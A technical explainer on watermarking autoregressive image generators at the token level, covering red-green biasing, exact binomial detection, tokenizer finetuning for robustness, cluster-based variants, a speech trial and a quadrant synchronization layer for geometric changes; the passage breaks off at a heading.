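# Watermarking autoregressive image generators at the token level

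## How image tokens are watermarked and how the mark is detected

An image watermark is a signal that viewers do not notice but a detector can find. Companies that run image generators want watermarks so they can establish that a picture came from their model. Post-hoc methods add the watermark to the finished picture, usually by making small changes to pixel values. Generation-time methods alter how the model makes its random choices, which changes the picture it produces.

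Text watermarks are usually added during generation. A language model writes in tokens, which are numbered units from a fixed list, and the provider can bias the choice of each one. An autoregressive image model also generates a sequence of discrete tokens, predicting each from those before it. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (June 2025), Nikola Jovanović and four colleagues at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR and ETH Zurich adapted a text watermark to such models and tested it on three of them. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

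### From pixels to tokens and back

An image has no natural alphabet, so developers first have to build one. They train an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a grid of vectors. In the models that matter here the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16, so a 256×256 image becomes a 16×16 grid of 256 vectors, each of which loosely describes one small patch. Next to the encoder stands the codebook, a numbered list of vectors. The tokenizer replaces each vector $z_i$ from the encoder with the number of the nearest codebook vector:

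$$s_i = \arg\min_j \lVert z_i - C_j \rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is entry $j$ of the codebook and $s_i$ is the resulting token. To turn tokens back into an image, the detokenizer looks up the codebook vector for each token and passes the grid of vectors through a decoder, a second network that outputs pixels. Developers usually train the encoder, codebook and decoder together, mainly so that the decoded image looks much like the original.

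A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learns to predict token sequences. To generate an image, it scores every entry in the codebook, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. It repeats these steps until the sequence is complete, and the decoder then turns the sequence into an image.

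The detector has to recover the tokens from the image by matching each vector to the nearest codebook entry. A small shift in a vector can bring it closer to a different entry, which changes the token number. Recovering tokens from text hardly ever changes them, but on one of the test models about a third of the image tokens come back different.

### The red-green scheme

Jovanović and colleagues adapted a watermark from a University of Maryland group. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described how to mark text by colouring the vocabulary. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) traces most watermarks for autoregressive image generators back to this scheme. For each new token, the generating program does the following.

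1. It lets the model compute its scores as usual.
2. It feeds a secret key and the previous h tokens into a hash function, which outputs a number.
3. It uses that number to seed a random number generator, which splits the codebook into green tokens (a share γ of the total) and red tokens (the rest).
4. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and samples the next token.

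The bias δ multiplies the odds of a green token by $e^\delta$. Suppose that γ is 0.25 and δ is 2. If green tokens together hold 25% of the probability, matching their share of the vocabulary, the bias raises this to about 71%. If red tokens instead hold 99%, the bias raises green only from 1% to about 7%, so the model still usually picks a red token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered a stricter version that forbids red tokens altogether, but argued against it because "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and banning "Obama" there would ruin the sentence.

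Detection needs the key and the tokenizer but not the transformer. The detector tokenizes the suspect image, recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. In an unmarked image each token has a chance γ of being green, because the colours have nothing to do with how the image came about. The number of green tokens then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The p-value is the probability of counting at least this many green tokens if the image carries no watermark:

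$$p = \Pr(X \ge S), \quad X \sim \text{Binomial}(T-h,\ \gamma)$$

with $S$ the green count and $T$ the number of tokens. The first h tokens drop out because they lack a full context.

A 256×256 image has 256 tokens. With h = 1 and γ = 0.25, 255 of them get a score, and about 64 of those would be green by chance. A count of 80 green tokens has a p-value of 0.0128 and a count of 81 has a p-value of 0.0089, so 81 is the smallest count that clears a 1% threshold. In the idealised case above, with 71% of tokens green, a freshly generated sequence would contain about 181 green tokens, so many tokens could change before detection and the count would still clear the threshold.

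Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not use the exact binomial distribution. They approximated it with a normal curve, the usual z-test, and the difference is not academic. At 80 green tokens the approximation gives about 0.0094, so it would flag an image that the exact test lets pass. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran detectors on 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia passages under ten different keys and found many more false alarms than the z-test predicted. They proposed the exact test, and Jovanović and colleagues took it over. (Pierre Fernandez is an author of both papers.)

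The exact test is still unreliable on repetitive text, because the binomial formula assumes independent tosses and the same context always produces the same split. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair occurs, so thirty repetitions of the name add thirty green tokens to the count from one toss. Fernandez and colleagues show an unmarked text full of repeated line breaks that got a p-value of $10^{-21}$. The remedy is to count each pair of context and token only once. With that rule, the observed false positive rates matched the theoretical ones, except at h = 0, where the theory still slightly underestimated them.

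Image tokens also repeat. A plain white background can produce the same token dozens of times in a row, and the detector of Jovanović and colleagues skips the duplicates. The 255 scored tokens in the example are therefore a maximum, and a picture of an object on a blank wall gives the test fewer tokens to score than a picture of a crowd.

### Settings, test models and assumptions

A longer context length h makes the watermark more secret but less robust. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) treats h as one of the scheme's adjustable parameters. With h = 1, altering one token can change its own colour and that of the next token; with h = 3, it can change the colours of four tokens. With h = 0, the split depends only on the key and is the same for every token, which makes the watermark the most robust but also, in text, the easiest to reverse-engineer. The section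 on removal and forgery discusses whether images are safer.

Jovanović and colleagues used δ = 2 and γ = 0.25 throughout, on these models:

| Model | What it generates | Image size | Tokens per image | Codebook size | h for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taming | Images of a given ImageNet class | 256×256 | 256 | 16,384 | 1 |
| Chameleon 7B | Text and images, mixed | 512×512 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 0 |
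| RAR-XL | Images of a given ImageNet class | 256×256 | 256 | 1,024 | 1 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Taming is the oldest of these generators, and RAR-XL was close to the state of the art in 2025.

The researchers chose the settings based on trials with Taming, using a version of the tokenizer that they had finetuned. They altered watermarked images by compression, blur, noise and brightening, then measured the share still detected when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images. This detection rate was 0.92 with the standard settings, 0.69 with δ halved to 1, and 0.97 with δ doubled to 4. Doubling δ also worsened image quality, raising FID from 16.3 to 18.8. FID measures how far generated images as a group lie from real ones, so lower is better. A green share of 0.5 gave a detection rate of 0.86. Longer contexts reduced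 the rate to 0.82 for h = 2 and 0.73 for h = 3.

Image tokens sit in a grid, so the researchers tried using the neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above left as the context, instead of the last three tokens generated. This did not help, and the rate fell a little further, to 0.69.

In one demonstration, Taming generated the upper half of an image without the watermark and then completed the lower half twice, once with the watermark and once without. The two lower halves differ in content, and neither looks tampered with. The image with the watermarked lower half still had a p-value of about $10^{-9}$ after the detector re-tokenized it.

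More tokens make the test stronger even when the green share falls slightly. Jovanović and colleagues calculate that 500 tokens at 28% green give a p-value of about 0.06, while 2,500 tokens at 27% green give almost 0.01. This helps with models like Chameleon, which can generate both an article and its illustrations. If text and image use the same γ, the detector can add their green counts and compute one p-value. The researchers tested this on 1,000 generated pairs of text and image, replacing some text tokens at random to imitate paraphrasing. With 10% of the text changed, text alone detected about 90% of pairs, and joint detection caught practically all of them. Joint detection stayed above 94% even when so much of the text had changed that text alone detected almost nothing. Strong noise in the image removed this advantage. The image then contributed mostly tokens whose colour was random,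 and with 10% of the text changed, joint detection fell below 60%, worse than using text alone.

This method assumes that the provider runs the model on its own machines and applies the bias while sampling. The transformer's weights are unchanged, so anyone who obtained them could generate images without the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues also assume that outsiders can only send requests and look at the results, without access to the tokenizer or detokenizer. That assumption fits a closed commercial service but not the test models, since the project's public code repository, Meta's *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, includes instructions for obtaining the Taming and RAR-XL tokenizers and an open substitute for Chameleon's, along with the finetuned changes to all three.

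The scheme also needs discrete tokens from a codebook, so it does not apply to models that generate continuous values or that combine autoregression with diffusion (the step-by-step removal of noise).

### Unused codes and lopsided splits

The p-value depends on the assumption that tokens in an unmarked image are green at the rate γ. That assumption may not hold for Taming, because its tokenizer in practice uses only 971 of the 16,384 codebook entries. The rest are dead codes, which neither the tokenizer nor the transformer ever outputs.

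A random split makes exactly a quarter of the whole codebook green, but the green share of the live codes varies from split to split. The number of green live codes follows a hypergeometric distribution (the distribution for drawing without replacement), with a mean of about 243 and a standard deviation of about 13. If a key gives a count two standard deviations above the mean, nearly 28% of the live codes are green. If the split were fixed and ordinary images used the live codes evenly, about 8% of unmarked images would then reach the 81-token threshold from the example above, instead of just under 1%. With h = 0 this error lasts as long as the provider keeps the key, while with h = 1 the split changes from context to context and such errors tend to cancel out.

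The program fixes this with a stratified split, colouring the live and dead codes separately so that the intended share of live codes is green. A quarter of the 971 live codes is 242.75, which the researchers rounded down to 242. This rounding errs on the side of missing a watermark.

They then checked the test on 50,000 unmarked images from Taming, using ten different keys. A sound test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 on unmarked images, and these were spread roughly evenly, both for each key and overall. The researchers also joined images into sequences of more than a million tokens, far longer than the detector would meet in use. There the p-values drifted up to around 0.8 instead of settling near 0.5. The formula assumed that 25% of tokens were green, but because of rounding the true share was 242/971, or 24.92%, and over a million tokens that small difference affected the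 result. When they put the true share into the formula, the p-values settled just below 0.5.

This is good evidence for Taming at h = 1, but it does not extend to the fixed split (h = 0) that Chameleon uses for images. Fernandez and colleagues had already found a small leftover error with a fixed split in text. Stratification fixes how many of the live codes are green, but images use some codes far more than others. Under a fixed split, a key that happens to colour the most common codes green would raise the green count on many unmarked images. Counting each code only once per image reduces this effect but cannot remove it, because the same common codes appear in many images. A provider that wanted to rely on h = 0 would benefit from first testing its own key on a large set of unmarked images.

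### The question of priority

Jovanović and colleagues wrote that no one had previously tried to watermark autoregressive image generators at the token level. The claim is still in the NeurIPS programme's abstract for *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, but judging by publication dates, it is wrong.

*Training-Free Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, May 2025) presented IndexMark, which sorts the codebook into pairs of similar vectors and colours one of each pair green and the other red. The model first generates the whole token sequence with its usual sampling. IndexMark then swaps red tokens for their green partners, except where the model had strongly preferred the red one, and the decoder turns the resulting sequence into an image. The detector looks for the mark by counting green tokens.

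*Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing*, by Hui, Song and colleagues (3 June 2025), comes closer still. They add a constant to the scores of green tokens during generation and use one green list for the whole image. This is the red-green scheme at h = 0, except that they draw the list from a small pool. They too call their study the first. On 13 June, Wu, Cui and colleagues followed with *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models*, in which they identify the "retokenization mismatch" between generated and re-read tokens as the main obstacle. Jovanović and colleagues published later that month, described the same obstacle under another name, and cited none of the three earlier papers. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, also from June 2025, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues again described their watermark as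 the first designed for autoregressive image models.

The papers appeared within weeks of one another, so the groups probably did not copy each other. The red-green scheme was well known, good autoregressive image models had recently become available, and several groups combined the two. Publication dates are a poor guide to who began first, since an earlier version of *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* was also on the programme of ICML 2025, another machine learning conference. The paper's statistics distinguish it more clearly than its date does, because Jovanović and colleagues use the exact test and checked it on unmarked images, while Tong and colleagues and Hui and colleagues rely on the normal approximation.

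No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses the scheme. Meta lists it, under the name WMAR, in a collection of open-source watermarking tools offered as research implementations, and mentions no product built on it. *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025), which describes Meta's video watermarking, presents a method that subtly changes pixel values and does not use token sampling.

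## When the image is re-read or compressed: finetuning the tokenizer

The detector reads its tokens from the finished image, perhaps after somebody has saved it as a JPEG. Jovanović and colleagues define the token match m as the fraction of generated tokens that survive this round trip:

$$m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(s_i = s'_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the token the transformer generated at position $i$ and $s'_i$ is the token the tokenizer reads there. The term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A model is reverse cycle-consistent if decoding its tokens to an image and tokenizing that image returns the same tokens, so that $m$ is close to 1.

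Text comes very near this standard. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's language models, write 1,000 answers, and after re-tokenizing the average match was 0.995. The rare exceptions arise when a model spells a word in pieces. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains "cons", "istent" and "consistent", so if a model writes the two pieces, the tokenizer reads back the single token. A sample of 1,000 images from Taming did much worse:

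| Change before re-reading | Average token match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 0.31 |
| Blur | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.17 |
| Doubled brightness | 0.11 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.02 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.01 |
| Crop | 0.01 |

One cause is that developers train image tokenizers for the opposite cycle, from image to tokens and back to image, and judge success by whether the picture still looks the same. The training images are ordinary pictures, while the detector has to read the decoder's output, which often differs subtly from such pictures. Standard training ensures only that the images, and the vectors before decoding and after encoding, differ little, according to *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026), but small differences can still change tokens.

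The other cause is sensitivity to position. Each token describes roughly one patch of the image, so a flip or a crop puts different content into nearly every patch. Those changes need a separate remedy, which the next section describes.

### How lost tokens erase the watermark

A rough calculation shows why a token match of 0.31 is so damaging. Suppose that 60% of the scored tokens in a Taming image are green when the model generates them, or 153 of 255. With h = 1, the detector recovers a token's colour reliably only if both the token and its predecessor survive, because the predecessor determines the split. If errors are independent, this happens with probability m². Otherwise the colour is random, and green with probability 0.25. The expected green share is then

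$$0.6\,m^2 + 0.25\,(1 - m^2) = 0.25 + 0.35\,m^2$$

For an unaltered image, with m = 0.66, this gives about 103 green tokens, well above the 81 needed to pass the binomial test at a 1% threshold. After JPEG compression, with m = 0.31, it gives about 72. The p-value is then about 0.13, so the detector misses the watermark.

With h = 0, only the token itself has to survive, so m replaces m² in the formula. The expected counts rise to 123 and 92 out of 256, and the detector would catch both images. Noise would still reduce the count to 79 and doubled brightness to 74, both just below the threshold.

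Real errors are not independent and probably cluster in certain parts of an image, which would leave more neighbouring pairs intact than m² implies. The token match rates are also averages, so the detector would still catch some compressed images. But the measurements fit the pattern. With the original tokenizer and a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99% of unaltered Taming images and an average of only 26% after blur, noise, JPEG compression or brightening.

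### Training the decoder and a copy of the encoder

Jovanović and colleagues train the decoder together with a copy of the encoder that is used only for detection. The decoder learns to produce images from which the copy can recover the tokens. The researchers keep the transformer, the codebook and the original encoder fixed because the transformer has learned to predict tokens with particular meanings. If training moved the codebook vectors or changed how the encoder assigns them, those meanings would shift and the developer would have to retrain the transformer, which takes far more compute than finetuning the tokenizer. The original encoder remains available for requests that include an image.

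The main loss measures how badly the round trip fails:

$$L_{\text{RCC}} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\lVert \hat z - E'(a(D(\hat z))) \rVert^2$$

Training starts from the codebook vectors $\hat z$ of a token sequence. The decoder D turns them into an image, which undergoes a randomly chosen alteration a (sometimes none), and the encoder copy E′ turns the result back into vectors. The loss is small when these vectors are close to the original ones. Training can reduce the loss gradually because it compares vectors rather than token numbers.

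On its own, this loss would allow the decoder to draw ugly but legible images. A second loss keeps its output close to that of the original decoder $D_0$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lVert D(\hat z) - D_0(\hat z) \rVert^2 + \text{LPIPS}(D(\hat z), D_0(\hat z))$$

The first term compares pixels, while LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Training minimises $L_{\text{RCC}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$ with λ = 1.

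Finetuning ran for ten epochs on token sequences from 50,000 ImageNet images. The first epoch used no alterations, and the second used mild ones, such as JPEG at qualities from 90 to 70. The next four epochs lowered the JPEG quality to between 80 and 40, and the last four to between 40 and 20, while blur, noise and brightening also grew stronger. The alterations also included small rotations and some crops. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the program compressed the image in the forward pass but computed the updates as if the compression had changed nothing.

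The researchers used the same training settings for all three models. Finetuning took two hours on 16 V100 chips for Taming, or 32 GPU-hours. It took 20 GPU-hours for Chameleon and 4 for RAR-XL, both on newer H200 chips.

### Detection after changes to pixel values

Valuemetric changes alter an image's pixel values, and include compression, blur, noise and brightening. The researchers compared the original tokenizer (Base), one finetuned on unaltered images (FT) and one finetuned on altered images (FT+Augs), using 1,000 watermarked images per model. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over the blur, noise, JPEG compression and doubled brightness used in the token match experiment.

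| Model | Base | FT | FT+Augs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taming | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Chameleon | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| RAR-XL | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

On unaltered images, the detection rate was at least 98% for all nine combinations. Finetuning mattered mainly at stricter thresholds for these images, where it clearly raised the detection rate. The token match on unaltered Taming images was always below 0.8 before finetuning and generally above 0.8 afterwards.

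Chameleon has the best starting point, as expected, because its images have four times as many tokens and, with h = 0, a misread token does not affect the colour of the next one.

All four test alterations fall within the range used to train FT+Augs, so these scores measure how well the tokenizer handles familiar kinds of damage. There is some evidence that finetuning also helps with unfamiliar kinds. Detection on Taming after neural compression, in which one network encodes an image compactly and another reconstructs it, rose from 0.48 to 0.79, even though training included no such compression.

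Even with finetuning, the token watermark has no advantage over conventional ones on altered images. Four post-hoc watermarks scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on the same altered Taming images, and between 0.92 and 0.99 on the other two models. The case for the token watermark therefore depends on its statistical test and its resistance to deliberate removal.

### What finetuning does to the images

In the researchers' own measurements, neither the watermark nor the finetuning harmed image quality. Unwatermarked images had an FID of 16.7 for Taming, 19.7 for Chameleon and 11.5 for RAR-XL, and none of the three variants had a higher FID. They also decoded the same tokens with the old and the new decoder and compared the results pixel by pixel. With the synchronization signal from the next section added, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 37.6 decibels for Taming, 39.5 for Chameleon and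 29.0 for RAR-XL. The typical difference was therefore about 3 brightness levels out of 255 for the first two models and about 9 for RAR-XL. RAR-XL gained the most from finetuning, and its decoder also changed the most.

A later measurement suggests that this change does reduce image quality. In *ClusterMark*, Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues (2025) generated images with RAR-XL using the best sampling settings its developers had reported, which gave an FID of 3.13 without a watermark. The FID was 4.23 with the published FT+Augs version, but only 3.14 with their own plain red-green watermark, which used the original decoder and a stronger bias (δ = 5). The loss therefore probably comes from the finetuned decoder, not the biased sampling. Jovanović and colleagues used the project's default sampling settings and had a baseline FID of 11.5, which may have made a loss of this size harder to see.

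In trials on Taming, stronger finetuning improved detection but degraded the images. Reducing λ to 0.1, which gives legibility more weight, raised valuemetric detection from 0.92 to 0.98 but left visible artifacts. Multiplying the learning rate by ten had the same two effects. Finetuning every component, including the codebook, raised detection to 1.00 and degraded the images most, as one would expect if the transformer's tokens no longer mean what they did. The researchers judged these variants from sample images and gave no FID. Raising λ to 10 barely changed detection (0.91), and dividing the learning rate by ten reduced it to 0.75.

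They also tried training on token sequences generated by the transformer instead of tokenized photographs, since the decoder has to handle generated sequences in use. Neither this nor a mixture of the two helped.

The watermark's settings involve a similar trade-off. The trials with δ showed that a stronger bias improves detection but worsens FID. Longer contexts lowered detection, in line with the calculation above, because a token's colour counts only if h + 1 consecutive tokens survive. They improved FID only slightly, from 16.3 for h = 1 to 15.7 for h = 2 and 15.9 for h = 3.

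### A trial with speech

Jovanović and colleagues also tried the method on Moshi, a model that generates speech as tokens. Its tokenizer describes each 80 milliseconds of sound with eight tokens from eight codebooks. The first token gives an approximation, and each later one encodes part of the error that remains. On unaltered speech, the average token match was only 0.36, ranging from 0.60 for the first codebook to around 0.25 for the last few. Watermarking one codebook gave too few tokens for the test, and watermarking all eight added too much noise, so the researchers marked the first four.

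Finetuning the audio tokenizer on recorded speech took a day on two H200 chips. It was then tested on 12-second clips generated from 1,000 prompts and compared with AudioSeal, a post-hoc audio watermark. Valuemetric changes to audio include noise, echo and filtering, and timing changes include speeding up and cropping.

| Version | Unaltered | Valuemetric changes | Timing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
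| Base | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| FT | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| FT+Augs | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| AudioSeal | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The basic watermark transferred well, and so did the benefit of training on altered samples. Finetuning without alterations sometimes made detection worse. On samples with moderate white noise, it reduced detection from 0.50 to 0.01, while finetuning with alterations (FT+Augs) raised it to 0.98. FT+Augs slightly lowered an automatic rating of speech quality, from 3.82 to 3.73, and the finetuned decoder sometimes added a light hum.

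The finetuning was mainly meant to increase the token match. It did so substantially for recorded speech that the researchers had tokenized, but barely for speech that Moshi generated. The researchers did not try training on generated speech, which might help, although the equivalent had not helped with images. Timing changes also remained an open problem.

### Giving similar tokens the same colour

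Finetuning is meant to prevent misreadings. Another approach limits their effect on the watermark by giving the same colour to tokens with similar codebook vectors. A token is usually misread as one with a similar vector, so the colour often stays the same.

Jovanović and colleagues tried this briefly on top of FT+Augs. They sorted Taming's codebook into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm for grouping nearby vectors, and gave all tokens in a cluster the same colour. Robustness improved consistently, but image quality dropped significantly. When the model's most likely token is red, its closest substitutes are now red too, so the bias pushes the model towards a token that looks different. The earlier scheme IndexMark instead pairs similar tokens and gives them opposite colours. Its swaps are hard to see, but a small misreading can easily turn green into red.

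Wu and colleagues avoid the quality problem with a different sampling rule. Their method, C-reweight, sorts the codebook into k clusters (100 or 200 in their tests). For each new token, it does the following:

1. The secret key and the previous token select one cluster, each with probability 1/k.
2. If the model gives that cluster a total probability P, the program accepts it with probability kP, or always if kP exceeds 1.
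3. If it rejects the cluster, it draws another from those with more than their equal share of probability, in proportion to the excess.
4. It samples a token from the chosen cluster according to the model's own probabilities.

A cluster with P below 1/k is therefore chosen with probability (1/k) × kP = P, the same as without the watermark, and step 3 adds the missing probability for the others. This kind of watermark is called distortion-free because the token probabilities are unchanged when averaged over the random selections. The detector counts how many tokens lie in the cluster that the key selected for them. With 200 clusters, an unmarked image of 4,096 tokens would have only about 20 hits by chance, so a fairly small number of surviving tokens is enough to detect the watermark.

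Wu and colleagues tested C-reweight on Emu3, an autoregressive model with a codebook of 32,768 entries, generating 500 images for each of four prompt collections. With 200 clusters, the watermark was detected in 99% of unaltered images at a 1% false positive rate, well above the rate for most other distortion-free watermarks. A red-green watermark with a fixed split and δ = 2 did about as well, at 98% to 99%. After noise that changed pixels by up to 8 levels out of 255, the detection rate was 78% for C-reweight and 79% for the fixed split, while a red-green watermark with h = 1 fell to 19%. C-reweight was therefore about as robust as the fixed split, without the distortion. The robustness tests covered only noise, not JPEG compression or blur. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) applies the combination of clusters and distortion-free sampling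 to audio.

*ClusterMark* (Lukovnikov and colleagues, CVPR 2026) stays closer to the red-green scheme. It sorts the codebook into 64 clusters, colours whole clusters, and uses the previous token's cluster as the context. If a token is misread as another in the same cluster, its colour and the split for the next token stay the same. C-reweight still depends on recovering the previous token exactly.

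The method described so far requires no training. To make it more robust, the researchers train a classifier, a copy of the encoder with a new output layer, to predict the original token or its cluster from an altered image. Training used 100,000 unwatermarked images from the generator and took about 12 hours on one A40 GPU. The decoder is unchanged, so a provider could improve the classifier later and use it on images already in circulation. By contrast, Jovanović and colleagues' finetuned decoder has to be in place before an image is generated.

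Lukovnikov and colleagues compared the methods on RAR-XL, using 2,000 watermarked images and harsher alterations than in the tests above. The columns after FID give detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | FID | JPEG, quality 20 | Blur | Noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT+Augs | 4.23 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 64 clusters, no training | 3.96 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
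| Token classifier, no clusters | 3.14 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 64 clusters and token classifier | 3.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clusters alone do worse than finetuning on every alteration. Clusters with the classifier do better than finetuning, though the difference for JPEG is negligible. The largest gap, for salt-and-pepper noise (random specks), is weak evidence for comparing the two designs, because the classifier was trained on such noise and FT+Augs was not. Both were trained on blur and ordinary noise, where the advantage is still large. Part of the advantage may come from the stronger bias, since ClusterMark used δ = 5 and Jovanović and colleagues used δ = 2.

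Clustering reduces image quality here too, raising FID from 3.13 to 3.96, and using fewer clusters reduces it further. The supplement to *ClusterMark* (2026) reports that LlamaGen, another autoregressive generator, had an FID of 4.36 without clusters, 4.85 with 64 and 22.08 with 8 at 384×384 pixels. Average detection under milder alterations, without a classifier, was 0.77, 0.91 and 0.93 respectively, so going from 64 clusters to 8 improved detection only slightly and made the images much worse. A weaker bias seems to avoid the loss of quality. On RAR-XL with δ = 2, 64 clusters and a cluster classifier, FID was 3.06 and average detection under the milder alterations was 0.95.

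ClusterMark detects watermarks well, but its statistics are weaker. With some keys, unmarked images with large white areas had far too many green tokens, because the pair formed by two neighboring white patches happened to be green and the detector counted it each time. ClusterMark tried eight keys and kept the best. It then measured detection on new images, with a threshold set on 2,000 unmarked ones, so the comparison in the table does not depend on the binomial formula. A provider that wanted valid p-values would have to skip repeated pairs, as Jovanović and colleagues do. This would leave fewer tokens to score, because repeats are more common with only 64 clusters.

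## When the image is flipped, rotated or cropped: the synchronization layer

Finetuning the tokenizer gives almost no protection against geometric changes, which move pixels rather than alter their values. Jovanović and colleagues rotated watermarked images by 10°, flipped them horizontally, or cropped them to the top-left part and enlarged it to the original size. Even with the tokenizer finetuned on altered images (FT+Augs), the average detection rate was between 0.01 and 0.03, close to the 0.01 expected from unmarked images.

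A flip moves each patch and also mirrors its content, and the mirroring alone seems to change most tokens. On Chameleon, where a token's colour does not depend on its position (h = 0), rearranging the tokens would not change the green count, but the average detection rate after a flip was 0.02. More training would probably not help, because a mirrored photograph of a dog looks like an ordinary one and contains no information about where each patch used to be.

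### Trying every position

The detector could instead undo every plausible change in turn and run the test on each result. Trying rotations from −20° to 20° in one-degree steps, each with and without a flip, would take 82 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, 56% of unmarked images would pass at least one of them. *A possible solution to the difficult problem of geometrical distortion*, which deals with earlier image watermarks, treats these false positives as a bigger problem than computing time. The acceptable false positive rate for an application limits how many changes the detector can try to undo.

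A provider can compensate by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 82 tests on a 256×256 image, this raises the required number of green tokens from 81 to 91, which many watermarked images would still reach. Crops are much harder to search for. If a crop can keep 50% to 100% of the width and of the height, one-percent steps give about 1.76 million combinations. Lukovnikov and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per check with the Jovanović detector on RAR-XL, so a full search would take nearly five hours per image.

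### Four messages in four quadrants

Jovanović and colleagues add a second hidden signal, the synchronization layer, from which the detector can estimate how the image was transformed. Watermarking researchers had used such signals long before generative models. This layer uses WAM, the post-hoc watermark from *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), which can hide different messages in different parts of an image. In its developers' tests, WAM located the marked regions accurately after cropping and enlargement.

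After the decoder produces an image, the program writes a different 32-bit message into each quadrant. The messages are $0^{32}$ and $1^{16}0^{16}$ on the left and $0^{16}1^{16}$ and $1^{32}$ on the right, where $0^{16}1^{16}$ means sixteen zeros followed by sixteen ones. Any two of them differ in at least 16 bits, so the detector can misread several bits and still recognise the message. The program leaves unmarked strips between the quadrants. These are 18 pixels wide in a 256×256 image and 36 pixels wide in Chameleon's larger images.

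When an image comes in for checking, the program does the following.

1. It uses WAM to estimate, for every pixel, the probability that the pixel carries a mark and the most likely message. It keeps pixels with a probability above 0.5 whose message is fewer than 6 bits away from one of the four.
2. It attempts a correction only if it finds all four messages and the pixels it kept cover at least 70% of the image. Otherwise it leaves the image alone.
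3. For each angle from −20° to 20°, it rotates the map of messages back and looks for the vertical and the horizontal line that best separate the quadrants. The cost of a line is the number of pixels on the wrong side of it.
4. It repeats the calculation on a mirrored map. If the cost is lower, it concludes that someone flipped the image.
5. It picks the combination of angle, lines and flip with the lowest cost, reverses the change and runs the watermark test on the result.

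The program chooses the correction without looking at the green count, so it runs only one test per image and the false positive rate does not increase. The four messages could also serve as evidence that the image came from the model, but Jovanović and colleagues rely on the green count because it gives a p-value with a known error rate.

In the researchers' example, a watermarked image with the synchronization signal in place has a p-value of $5 \cdot 10^{-38}$. A horizontal flip raises it to 0.66, a value an unmarked image might have. The program detects the flip and reverses it, which returns the p-value to $5 \cdot 10^{-38}$.

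The program can undo only some crops. If someone keeps the left three quarters of an image and stretches them to full width, the vertical line moves from the middle to two thirds of the way across. The program can then work out how much is missing, shrink the image and pad the gap. But the lines give only two numbers, their horizontal and vertical positions, while an arbitrary crop has four unknowns, its width, its height and the two coordinates of its position. The method therefore assumes that one corner of the original survives. A crop from the exact centre leaves both lines in the middle, so the program cannot tell it from an uncropped image. A crop that removes a whole quadrant fails the condition in step 2. Jovanović and colleagues expect that a more elaborate pattern could handle arbitrary crops.

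### What the quadrants gain and cost

The table compares detection rates for FT+Augs with and without the synchronization layer, again at a 1% false positive rate. The geometric score is the average over the rotation, flip and crop described above, all of which the method can handle in principle.

| Model | Geometric, without | Geometric, with | Valuemetric, without | Valuemetric, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
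| Taming | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Chameleon | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| RAR-XL | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The small rotations used in finetuning make the tokenizer tolerant of slight errors in the estimated angle. On unaltered images, detection fell by at most two percentage points.

The loss on valuemetric changes comes from false corrections. Moderate noise or compression can distort the map of messages enough that the program detects a rotation or crop that never happened. When the program tries to reverse it, it scrambles most of the tokens. Severe changes often cause fewer false corrections, because they destroy the signal completely and the program leaves the image alone. Gaussian noise disturbed the signal most.

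A provider could probably avoid much of this loss by testing the image both with and without the correction and halving the p-value threshold for each test. For a 256×256 image, that raises the required number of green tokens only from 81 to 83.

The extra signal also slightly reduced image quality on Taming, where the FID was 17.3, compared with 16.7 for unwatermarked images. The other two models showed no increase in FID. Synchronization lengthened a full evaluation run on Taming from about half an hour to an hour and a half.

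The researchers tried the same idea on speech, using AudioSeal to mark alternating stretches of about half a second. The detector was supposed to use the timing of the marks to work out how much someone had sped up or shifted the recording. It succeeded in an example with the first 0.84 seconds cut off, but speeding the audio up by 5% made the marks too noisy to read reliably.

### SyncSeal: predicting the corners

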